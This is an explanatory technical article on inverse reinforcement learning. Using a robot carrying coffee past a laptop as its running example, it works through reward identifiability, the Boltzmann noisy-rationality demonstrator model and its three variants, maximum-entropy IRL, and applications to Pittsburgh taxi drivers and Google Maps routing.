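# Noisy rationality in inverse reinforcement learning, and demonstrations that are inconsistent or incomplete

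## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. It represents what they want as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state, or each state and action, a number for how good it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first treated it formally, as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a decision process. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to teach machines skills by example and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

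Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and conclude that the two reached similar mathematics from different starting points. Both fields must assume something about how people's wants produce their behaviour, and people do not reliably behave as the usual assumptions require.

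### The decision process

Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it. The person steers the arm from one side to the other while the robot records the movement. The recording is a *demonstration*, and the person is the *demonstrator*. IRL describes such a task as a *Markov decision process*.

A *state* is a situation the task can be in. Here it is the position of the cup, which can be at the start, above the laptop, on one of two clear squares beside it, or at the far side. An *action* is a move the arm can make. From the start, the arm can go "across", onto the square above the laptop and then to the far side, or "around", by way of the two clear squares. The *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For an arm that never slips, they are all 0 or 1. With a clumsier arm, "around"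 might swing the cup over the keyboard one time in ten. The process is "Markov" because these chances depend only on the present state and action.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions from start to end. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its discounted rewards.

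Now let each move cost 1, let delivery earn 10, and let passing over the laptop cost a further amount w. Moves, deliveries and passes over the laptop are *features*, measured aspects of the behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The robot knows everything except w, which stands for how much the person minds a cup of coffee above the keyboard. With γ = 0.9 the two routes have these returns:

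- across: (−1 − w) + 0.9 × (−1 + 10) = 7.1 − w
- around: −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1 + 10) = 5.39

The *optimal action value*, Q\*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the equation

Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. After the first move neither route leaves the arm any further choice, so the two returns above are also the values of Q\* at the start. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q\*. If w is 4, "around" wins by 5.39 to 3.1. The two routes tie when w is 1.71.

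### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions

A robot could instead learn a direct mapping from states to actions, without a reward, which is called behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's chief weakness. Small errors carry the robot into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes larger errors. In the book's example, a robot learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If it only copies the expert, it may learn to turn right at a certain junction but have no action to copy at a junction the expert never passed, whereas a robot that has learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that aren't in the demonstrations. Likewise, if someone moves the laptop, a robot that copies the old arm movement may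 pass straight over it, while a robot that knows w can plan a new movement.

Economists want to know people's preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate, so past behaviour is little help in predicting the effect of a tax cut. Rawat and Rust describe a research team that estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then computed how the owners would behave under tax rates Denmark had never tried. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality.

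How accurate the reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who only wants good imitation can accept an incorrect reward as long as it helps the robot imitate, but someone who wants to know the person's preferences can't. Planning around a moved laptop is closer to the second case, because the robot will act on parts of the reward that played no role in the original demonstrations.

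### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the person carries the cup around the laptop every time, and the robot assumes that the person always chooses the best route, it can conclude only that w is at least 1.71. Penalties of 2, 4 and 400 fit the demonstrations equally well, but the difference can matter if the table changes. Adding a third clear square to the detour lowers its return to about 3.85. A person with w = 4 would still go around, since the direct route returns only 3.1, but a person with w = 2 would go across for a return of 5.1.

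The problem is harder when the robot does not know the other weights either. Ng and Russell used the term *degeneracy* for the difficulty that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition that a reward depending only on the state must meet for the observed policy to be optimal. In every state, the expected value of the next state must be at least as high under the person's action as under any other action. If all rewards are zero, all values are zero, so the condition holds for any behaviour. Rescaling is a milder case. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every return by ten, so the best route stays the best.

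*Potential shaping* is harder to see. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the γΦ(s′) added at each step cancels the −Φ(s) added at the next, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Every return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

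A two-state version of the cup task shows how misleading the result can look. The cup is either at the start or delivered. The robot can deliver it for a reward of 10 or wait for a reward of 0, and nothing more happens after delivery. Suppose γ is again 0.9, the start has a potential of 20, and the delivered state has a potential of 0. Delivering then earns 10 + 0 − 20 = −10, and each step of waiting earns 0 + 18 − 20 = −2.

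| Behaviour | Original first reward | Original return | Shaped first reward | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Wait one step, then deliver | 0 | 9 | −2 | −11 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 | −2 | −20 |

All three returns have fallen by exactly 20, so delivering at once is still best, even though someone who read only the shaped rewards would think that this person dislikes having the cup delivered. No number of demonstrations in this setting could distinguish the two rewards. Statisticians call such a reward only *partially identifiable*, because several candidates would fit equally well even with unlimited data.

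This does no harm while the robot stays in the setting where it learned, but it can do harm elsewhere. If the discount factor drops to 0.5, the original reward still favours delivery. Under the shaped reward, however, waiting for ever gives a total reward of −4 and delivering gives −10, so the robot never moves. If the potential is 120 instead of 20, a smaller drop in the discount factor, to 0.89, has the same effect.

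A change in the transition probabilities can also make a learned reward unreliable, for a different reason. Behaviour depends on the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, so a learner can shift reward from one outcome to another without changing its predictions, and can assign any reward to an outcome that never happens. For example, an arm that never slips provides no evidence about the reward for slipping. If the learned reward is then used for an arm that slips one time in ten, an arbitrary number influences that arm's behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that the usual methods cannot guarantee transfer, however small the change in transition probabilities. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next. Some pairs of rewards that fit equally well in the old setting are at or near the greatest possible distance from each other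 in the new one, where distance is based on how badly a policy chosen under one reward can perform under the other.

That result concerns the worst case, and it is in tension with the main argument for inferring rewards. The successes with maps and car taxes suggest that inference often works better in practice. One reason is that designers fix much of the reward's form beforehand. If the robot takes the penalty for a move and the value of a delivery as known, and infers only w, the shaped alternatives are ruled out. But this relies on an assumption about the person that came from the designer, not from the demonstrations.

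### Data, a demonstrator model and a way to choose

Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires data, a *demonstrator model*, and a way to choose among the rewards that fit. The data are usually a limited set of recorded trajectories, not the person's full policy. The demonstrator model is the assumed rule for how likely each behaviour is, given a reward function. To choose among rewards, Ng and Russell picked the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from worse ones. Other methods use a *regulariser*, a term in the calculation that favours, for instance, small weights. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir used a *prior*, a probability for each reward before any demonstration, and combined it with the evidence from the expert's actions.

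*Maximum likelihood* picks the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. The *posterior* is the probability of each reward given the demonstrations. It is proportional to the reward's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward.

The demonstrator model can matter more than anything in the data. In the larger-table example, suppose the robot has seen the person act only once, taking the cup *across*, over the laptop. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the penalty w is either 0 or 4, with equal prior probability. Going across is better if w = 0, and going around is better if w = 4.

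If the robot assumes that the demonstrator always takes the better route, the action proves that w is 0, and the robot will carry coffee over the keyboard. If it assumes that the demonstrator is noisy and takes the better route only 80 per cent of the time, the posterior probability of w = 0 is 0.8, and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The robot still goes across, despite a one in five chance that the person minds a good deal. If it assumes that the joystick's left and right are swapped, so that the arm always takes the route the person meant to avoid, the action proves that w is 4. The same recorded movement therefore gives an expected penalty of 0, 0.8 or 4, depending on what the robot assumes about the person.

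Assuming a perfect demonstrator also fails when the person behaves inconsistently. If the same person goes around the laptop on the next trip, neither candidate penalty can explain both trips, so the inference produces no answer. Under the noisy model, the two penalties return to even odds. Because people do vary, most methods in use allow for some noise, commonly through the Boltzmann model, in which better behaviour is exponentially more likely.

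Noise of a known kind helps in inferring the reward. An optimal demonstrator shows only which action is best. If a demonstrator makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, the frequency of those mistakes also shows how far apart the options are. Skalse and Abate prove that under the Boltzmann model, with a known amount of noise, unlimited data rule out the zero reward (unless the person really is indifferent) and determine the reward's scale. The data still can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping or by shifting reward between outcomes, but all of these rewards rank every policy correctly in the original setting.

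The proof holds only if the person behaves as the model requires. Skalse and Abate regard an error-free model as out of reach, because fully explaining how human preferences produce behaviour would amount to solving many of the main problems of psychology and decision science. The robot also cannot identify the right model from the recordings alone, since a different reward combined with different mistakes can produce the same actions. There will therefore always be some mismatch between the assumed demonstrator and the real one. Whether it spoils the inferred reward depends on the kind of mismatch. A robot that overestimates how careful its teacher is may still learn to keep coffee away from laptops, but one that has overlooked a swapped joystick will learn the reverse.

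## The Boltzmann model of a noisily rational demonstrator

The Boltzmann model, which researchers also call noisy rationality, assumes that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If option c has value v(c), then

P(c) = exp(β × v(c)) / Σ exp(β × v(c′)),

where the sum runs over the *choice set*, all the options c′ that the person could have chosen. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always taking the best option. A negative β would describe someone who favours the worse ones.

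The formula is much older than IRL. Its name comes from physics, where it gives the probability that a system is in a given state, with energy in place of value. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with probability proportional to its weight. His rule becomes the Boltzmann model if the weight is the exponential of the value. Economists call the same formula the *logit* model. Daniel McFadden applied it to single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. Ramachandran and Amir brought it into IRL in 2007 with their Bayesian method. Two years later Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used it in cognitive science to model how people work out someone's goal by watching them move, a process they called inverse planning.

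### Working forwards and backwards

Suppose three routes across the table have returns of 3, 2 and 0. At β = 1 the exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5. The person therefore takes the three routes with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Other values of β spread the choices differently:

| β | Route worth 3 | Route worth 2 | Route worth 0 | Average return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
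| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the gap between the best return, 3, and the person's average return.

The ratio between the probabilities of two options is exp(β × the difference in their values), so only differences in value matter, and adding 100 to all three returns would not change the probabilities in the table. The demonstrator is therefore less likely to make a mistake that loses a lot of value than one that loses a little.

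IRL uses this relation in reverse. Suppose a person takes route A on seven trips out of ten and route B on the other three, and let the gap be the value of A minus the value of B. If these frequencies equal the probabilities, then exp(β × gap) = 7/3, so the gap is ln(7/3)/β, or about 0.85/β. In the cup task, going around the laptop returns 5.39 and going across returns 7.1 − w, so the gap is w − 1.71. A person who goes around on seven trips out of ten therefore has a penalty w of about 1.71 + 0.85/β, which is 2.56 if β = 1. If the robot assumed a perfect demonstrator, only a penalty of exactly 1.71, at which the two routes tie, could explain the same ten trips.

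With only ten trips, the estimate depends heavily on each one. At β = 1, one more trip around the laptop would have raised the estimated gap to 1.39, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.41.

### The rationality coefficient and the scale of the reward

The estimate of w also depends heavily on β. The same ten trips imply a penalty of 2.1 if β = 2 and of 10.2 if β = 0.1. More trips would not show which β is right, because β and the value appear in the formula only as a product. Someone with a weak preference who acts on it carefully makes the same choices as someone with a strong preference who acts on it carelessly. For any reward function, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. This is why Skalse and Abate's proof that demonstrations determine the reward's scale requires a known amount of noise.

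Many methods therefore leave β out, which is the same as setting it to 1, and let the reward weights absorb it. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) keeps β separate because it makes the model easier to interpret and fit. He concedes that β can look redundant, since a suitable cost function could produce any distribution on its own.

The scale of the learned reward doesn't matter to a robot that only has to find the best route, but it matters when someone compares people. If the learned penalty for passing over the laptop is 2 for one person and 4 for another, the second person may mind twice as much or may be half as erratic. Ratios within one person's reward, such as the laptop penalty relative to the penalty for an extra move, are safer to interpret because they don't depend on β.

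A designer who already knows part of the reward can estimate β and w separately. Suppose the designer knows that two clear routes differ in return by exactly 1. A person who takes the better one 73 per cent of the time must have a β of 1, and the designer can then use that value to find w. This works only if the designer is right about the known part of the reward and the person is equally noisy in both choices.

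### Three models that share the name

The formula doesn't specify what counts as an option when a task has several steps. Researchers have defined options in three ways, and they loosely call all three "Boltzmann" or "noisily rational".

In the *trajectory version*, the person chooses among complete trajectories, as if picking from a list of every possible route. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return, with β absorbed into the reward weights.

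In the *action-value version*, the person chooses one action at a time. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β × Q\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the return from taking a and then acting as well as possible. This is Ramachandran and Amir's model, and Skalse and Abate reserve the term "Boltzmann rationality" for it. Machine-learning researchers call the formula a *softmax*, here taken over optimal action values. Oddly, the model assumes that the person evaluates each action as though they would make no mistakes afterwards, even though it also assumes that they keep making them.

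The third version is *maximum causal entropy*, from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Here too the person chooses one action at a time, but the formula uses "soft" values in place of Q\*:

Q_soft(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q_soft(s, a)).

The first sum runs over the possible next states and the second over the available actions. The first line is the equation for Q\*, except that it uses V_soft where an optimal planner would use the maximum of the action values. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth substitute for that maximum. It is never smaller than the maximum, and it exceeds it by more when several actions are good. As β grows, this excess shrinks to zero and Q_soft approaches Q\*.

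An example shows how the versions differ. Let β be 1, and suppose action A leads to one option worth 1 and action B leads to two options worth 1 each.

- In the trajectory version there are three equally good trajectories, each with a probability of 1/3. Two of them begin with B, so B has a probability of 2/3.
- In the action-value version, the best return after either action is 1, so B has a probability of 1/2.
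- In maximum causal entropy, the soft value of A is 1 and that of B is ln(e + e), or about 1.69. This makes B twice as probable as A, with a probability of 2/3.

The trajectory version and maximum causal entropy always agree when outcomes are certain and later rewards carry no discount.

Ziebart and colleagues used a similar example against the action-value version. Three equally good roads lead from one town to another, and two of them share their first stretch. The action-value version gives the separate road 50 per cent of the traffic and the other two 25 per cent each, and it predicts a different split for the journey home. This happens because it compares the options at each junction rather than whole routes. It can even give a worse route a higher probability than the best one. If A leads to a single option worth 1, and B leads to two options worth 1.2 and 1.1, the action-value version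 gives the option worth 1 a probability of 0.45 and the best option only 0.29. The trajectory version ranks the three correctly, at 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33. However, its predictions depend on how many similar routes the choice set contains.

### When the outcome depends on luck

The trajectory version has its own fault when actions have random outcomes. A trajectory includes both the person's actions and their outcomes, and the formula assigns higher probabilities to trajectories with higher returns. A trajectory whose return is high because of luck therefore gets a high probability, as though the person had chosen the outcomes.

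Suppose the person can carry the cup steadily, for a guaranteed return of 5, or slide it across the table, which succeeds one time in ten for a return of 10 and otherwise returns 0. The slide's expected return is only 1. At β = 1, both action-by-action versions use the expected returns and give the slide a probability of about 0.02. In the trajectory version, the slide's weight is the average of the exponentials of its possible returns, 0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9 × exp(0), or about 2,200. The steady carry's weight is exp(5), or about 148, so the slide's probability is about 0.94.

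| Version | Probability proportional to | B, with two equal options | Sliding the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | exp(β × return of the whole trajectory) | 2/3 | 0.94 |
| Action-value | exp(β × Q\*) | 1/2 | 0.02 |
| Maximum causal entropy | exp(β × Q_soft) | 2/3 | 0.02 |

A learner that relies on the trajectory version would wrongly conclude that a person who avoids a bad gamble does not much want the prize. If a person slides the cup on only 2 per cent of trips, and the learner knows every reward except the return from a successful slide, it will estimate that return at about 3.1 instead of 10.

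Ziebart and colleagues knew in 2008 that their formula was only approximate when transitions are random. They assumed that the randomness had a limited effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for a driver on a known road network. Maximum causal entropy does not need this assumption. It measures the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions so far, since a person cannot act on outcomes that have not happened yet. Unlike the earlier approximation, it also has a guarantee on its predictions. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that, among predictions based on the demonstrator's average features and the known transition probabilities, these have the smallest worst-case log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what the person did.

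They tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that hovers optimally, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. They then learned a cost function from these flights and built a controller that was optimal for it. The controller built with maximum causal entropy performed at least as well as the noisy flights and often better. A rival method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, did poorly because no cost function made such erratic flights optimal. The test favours the Boltzmann approach because the errors came from random noise added to the controller's actions.

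### Why the exponential?

The trajectory version follows from a principle for making predictions with limited information. Suppose a learner knows only the demonstrator's average *feature counts*, such as the average number of squares crossed above the laptop. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a learner that matches these averages earns as much reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are.

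Many patterns of behaviour have the same averages. Imagine three routes of equal length that cross 0, 1 and 2 squares above the laptop, and a person who crosses one square on average. This person might always take the middle route, or alternate between the outer two, or use all three equally. Ziebart and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by choosing the distribution with the greatest *entropy*,

H = −Σ P(ξ) × ln P(ξ),

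where ξ stands for a trajectory. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Maximising it adds no preference beyond those the averages require, and in this example the result is that all three routes are equally likely.

The exponential comes out of the calculation. Write f(ξ) for the feature counts of a trajectory and f̃ for the demonstrator's average. The task is to maximise H subject to two constraints, that the expected feature counts equal f̃ and that the probabilities add up to 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint and maximises

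−Σ P(ξ) × ln P(ξ) + θ · (Σ P(ξ) × f(ξ) − f̃) + λ × (Σ P(ξ) − 1).

Here θ holds one multiplier for each feature, and the dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding up. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) is zero:

−ln P(ξ) − 1 + θ · f(ξ) + λ = 0.

Solving for the probability gives P(ξ) = exp(θ · f(ξ)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers θ act as the reward weights, so θ · f(ξ) is the return.

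This derivation justifies the exponential as the most cautious guess for someone who knows only the feature averages. It is not based on how people make mistakes. A learner that used other features would get a different distribution from the same argument.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts instead from Herbert Simon's argument in the 1950s that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. It models such a person as someone whose expected reward falls short of the best available by ε. Of the distributions with this shortfall, the one with the greatest entropy is again the Boltzmann model. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β. In the table of three routes above, an average loss of 0.36 corresponds to β = 1, and a loss of 1.33, the average when choosing at random, corresponds to β = 0. Larger losses give a negative β.

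Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which is true of their version of satisficing because it constrains only the average. Simon's satisficer applies a threshold to each option. Suppose three routes are worth 3, 2 and 0. Someone who accepts any route worth at least 2 might take each of the first two half the time, losing 0.5 on average compared with always taking the best route. A Boltzmann model with the same average loss has a β of about 0.75 and predicts probabilities of 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann model would infer from the even split that the routes worth 3 and 2 are equally good.

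Economists derive the formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person always takes the best action, but each action's value includes a random amount that the person can see and the observer can't. If these hidden amounts follow a *Gumbel distribution*, which is bell-like with a longer right tail, the person's choices follow a softmax from the observer's point of view. The spread of the hidden amounts, σ, takes the place of 1/β. For a sequence of choices, the model gives the same soft values as maximum causal entropy.

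This gives the soft values a concrete meaning. In the example with actions A and B, the person who picks B will later see the hidden amounts for two options and take the better one. Each option is worth 1 on average, but the expected value of the better of the two is 1.69 at β = 1, because the person sees the hidden amounts before choosing.

Recorded routes alone don't show which of the two interpretations is right, but the robot should act differently under each. If the person who goes around the laptop on seven trips out of ten made mistakes on the other three, the robot should always go around. If the person had a reason on those three that the robot could not see, perhaps that the lid was closed, then always going around would serve them less well than their own choices did.

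Outside the economic interpretation, it is less clear why soft values should describe a person. Skalse and Abate argue from people's limited ability. Someone choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster journey with several changes may prefer the direct train, because missing a connection would be a serious setback. Maximum causal entropy roughly captures this preference for plans that tolerate errors. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They cite Matejka and McKay, who derive a softmax from the cost of gathering information about the options, but that derivation covers only a single choice, not a sequence.

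### Maximum-entropy IRL step by step

*Maximum-entropy IRL* finds the reward weights that make the demonstrations most probable under the trajectory version. The probability of each demonstration is exp(θ · f(ξ)) / Z(θ). Taking logarithms and averaging over the demonstrations gives

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ).

The first term rises as the weights give the demonstrated routes a higher return, and the second rises as they give any route a higher return, so the learner cannot improve the fit by raising every return at once. The sum Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ξ)) over all trajectories is the *partition function*.

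To improve the weights, the learner needs the slope of L. The slope of ln Z is the average feature count that the model expects, so

slope of L = demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts.

If the demonstrator crosses the laptop less often than the model predicts, the slope is negative and the learner lowers the weight for crossing it. When outcomes are certain, every local maximum of L is also a global maximum, so repeating this step leads to weights that maximize L.

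Here is the whole procedure on the three routes that cross 0, 1 and 2 squares above the laptop. A person makes ten trips, six by the clear route and two by each of the others, for an average of 0.6 squares. The only unknown is θ, the reward for each square crossed. Starting from zero, the learner adds the slope to θ at each update:

| Update | θ | Expected squares | Demonstrated minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
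| Start | 0 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.74 | −0.14 |
| 2 | −0.54 | 0.66 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| Limit | −0.64 | 0.60 | 0 |

The learner infers that each square above the laptop lowers the person's reward by 0.64, with β set to 1. With this weight, the model predicts shares of 0.55, 0.29 and 0.15 for the three routes, while the person's actual shares were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The model matches the average number of squares exactly but the individual shares only roughly, because the calculation uses only that average, f̃, from the demonstrations. If the person had taken the clear route seven times and the worst route three times, the average would also be 0.6 squares, and the learner would infer the same weight.

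Z is easy to add up with three routes, but in a realistic task the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ten moves with four directions each give more than a million trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them with a two-pass calculation.

The *backward pass* works from the destination back to the start. It gives each state s a number Z_s, the total weight of all the routes from s to the destination. For each action available in s, the learner multiplies the exponential of the immediate reward by the next state's Z value. Z_s is the sum of these products, and an action's probability is its product divided by Z_s. In the example with A and B, the product is e for A and 2e for B, so B again has a probability of 2/3.

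The *forward pass* starts with the demonstrator's starting states and uses the action probabilities to calculate how often the modeled demonstrator visits each state. Multiplying these frequencies by each state's features and summing over states gives the expected feature counts, which the learner can use to update the weights.

When transitions are random, the 2008 backward pass averages the Z_s of the possible next states, while the 2010 method averages their logarithms. This change stops the model from treating chance outcomes as if the demonstrator had chosen them.

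The partition function can also fail to exist. A road network with loops contains infinitely many routes, and their weights may add up to infinity even if every road has a cost. Suppose two loops start and end at the same junction and each costs c. There are 2^k ways to drive k loops in a row, each with a weight of exp(−c × k), so the total is infinite unless c is greater than ln 2, about 0.69. The action-value version does not have this problem because it uses only the best continuation.

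### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues developed the trajectory version to model drivers. They collected position data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and the features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They discarded about 30 per cent of some 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips. To save time, they compared each trip only with a fixed set of reasonably good routes.

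In 53.0 per cent of trips, the model's most likely route between the start and destination shared at least 90 per cent of its distance with the driver's route. The fastest route met that threshold in 43.1 per cent of trips, and maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated routes clearly the best, met it in 46.6 per cent. The action-value version reached 50.8 per cent when its prediction was the route with the lowest total learned cost. So of the roughly ten-percentage-point improvement over the fastest route, about two points came from the choice between the two Boltzmann models, and the rest came from learning the drivers' preferences.

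In 2008 this was, as far as the researchers knew, the largest IRL problem anyone had attempted. The later work on Google Maps, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), used a network of 200 million states and measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the traveller's. For driving worldwide, the rate rose from 42.8 per cent with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent with IRL, which is the relative gain of about 16 per cent. The 24 per cent gain was for two-wheelers, for which Google's engineers had data in fewer places.

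They also compared several demonstrator models for driving in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for a simple weighted sum of features and for a much larger reward that combined a neural network with a separate weight for every road segment.

| Demonstrator model | Weighted sum of features | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best route | 42.4 | 46.8 |
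| Action-value version | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Trajectory version | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Receding-horizon mixture | 45.5 | 50.3 |

Allowing for noise raised the score by about three percentage points in each column. The advantage shrinks if each model uses the reward that suits it best, because the noiseless model reached 48.5 per cent with the segment weights alone. A richer reward helped the Boltzmann models by almost five points. The action-value and trajectory versions scored nearly the same for driving, and their order reversed for two-wheelers, at 55.5 per cent against 54.9.

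The mixture in the last row, which the engineers call Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, assumes the traveller chooses noisily for a set number of steps and then takes the best route. Ten noisy steps worked best, and training was 70 per cent faster than with the trajectory version. The engineers suggest that people may weigh all the routes nearby and rely on approximations further ahead. The evidence for this is thin, because the mixture's lead is only about 0.2 percentage points and the engineers counted results as significant at p-values below 0.122 rather than the usual 0.05.

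These scores measure whether the learned reward ranks the right route first, not whether people deviate from that route in the way the Boltzmann model predicts. In the same experiments, the trajectory version matched 49.2 per cent of routes with a separate weight for every road segment, against 45.4 per cent with the neural network alone. But the probabilities it gave to routes were far less accurate, with an average negative log-likelihood of 26.7 against 3.7, where lower is better.

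The demonstrations may also have made the method look better than it was. They came from people who were using the app's navigation, so some travellers were probably following its suggestions, and the engineers later counted the resulting routes as preferences.

A model can recommend better routes without having learned what people like. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large reward for the gated segment. This reward corrected for the map error and produced the right recommendation, but it is not evidence of how drivers feel about gates. The engineers acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect travellers' true preferences, even after careful filtering of the trips.

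## What the Boltzmann model requires of a demonstrator

A learner that uses the Boltzmann model will correctly infer what a person wants only if the person chooses as the formula describes. The formula relies on six assumptions about the person, and each has an observation that would count against it.

| Requirement | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Every available behaviour has some chance of occurring | A person often takes the second-best route but never the third-best |
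| Costly errors are rarer than cheap ones | A person makes an expensive mistake as often as a trivial one |
| Errors are independent between demonstrations | Yesterday's mistake helps to predict today's |
| One reward and one β hold throughout | The odds between the same two routes change when the person is tired or has practised |
| The demonstrator knows the dynamics and considers every option | Telling the person about a hazard or a route changes their choice, although they want the same things as before |
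| The odds between two options ignore all the others | Adding a third route changes how often the person takes the first relative to the second |

To test whether a person's choices fit the Boltzmann model, an experimenter must either know the person's reward beforehand or compare their choices under different conditions. If the experimenter only records how often the person chooses each option from a single list, almost any set of frequencies will fit the model under a suitable reward.

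The formula never gives an option a probability of zero. With routes worth 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, the worst route has a probability of about 3.5 per cent, so a person has less than a one in a thousand chance of avoiding it on 200 trips in a row. If they do avoid it on all 200 trips but take the middle route on a quarter of them, no other β will fit either, because a β high enough to explain why they never take the worst route would make the middle route much less common than a quarter of trips.

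The formula also implies that errors that lose more reward are rarer. Slips of the hand need not follow this rule. Suppose a person always means to steer the cup around the laptop, but on one trip in twenty their hand slips and the cup goes across. The odds of going around are 19 to 1, so a learner with β = 1 will estimate the penalty w at 1.71 + ln(19), or about 4.65, whether the person's real penalty is 5 or 400.

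*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates independence between errors with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes A four days in a row. If the learner already knows the reward and cannot revise it, the Boltzmann model still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, because in the model an action depends only on the present state, not on the person's history. If B is worth 3, A is worth 2 and the third route is worth 0, with β = 1, the probability of four days in a row on A is about one in 220, and the predicted probability of A on the fifth day is still 26 per cent. Real people have habits, as later evidence on repeated errors confirms. A learner that doesn't know the reward has a different problem, because it counts one habit, repeated four times, as four separate pieces of evidence that A is better.

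Practice also breaks the independence, as Lerner points out, and it can change β. Suppose a person is careful on half their trips, with β = 3, and chooses at random on the other half. Over all trips, they take the routes worth 3, 2 and 0 about 64, 19 and 17 per cent of the time. The odds between the first two routes imply a β of 1.2, while the odds between the last two imply 0.07. A learner that assumed a β of 1 throughout would estimate the worst route's value as only 0.13 below the middle one's, when the true difference is 2.

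Finally, the values in the formula come from the real transition probabilities and the full choice set. A person who wrongly believes that something blocks the clear route will carry the cup over the laptop, and the learner will infer that they hardly mind doing so. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe someone who crosses a city by taxi because it never occurs to them to borrow a friend's bicycle. A learner that assumed they had considered the bicycle might infer that they like taxis.

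### Near-copies of an option

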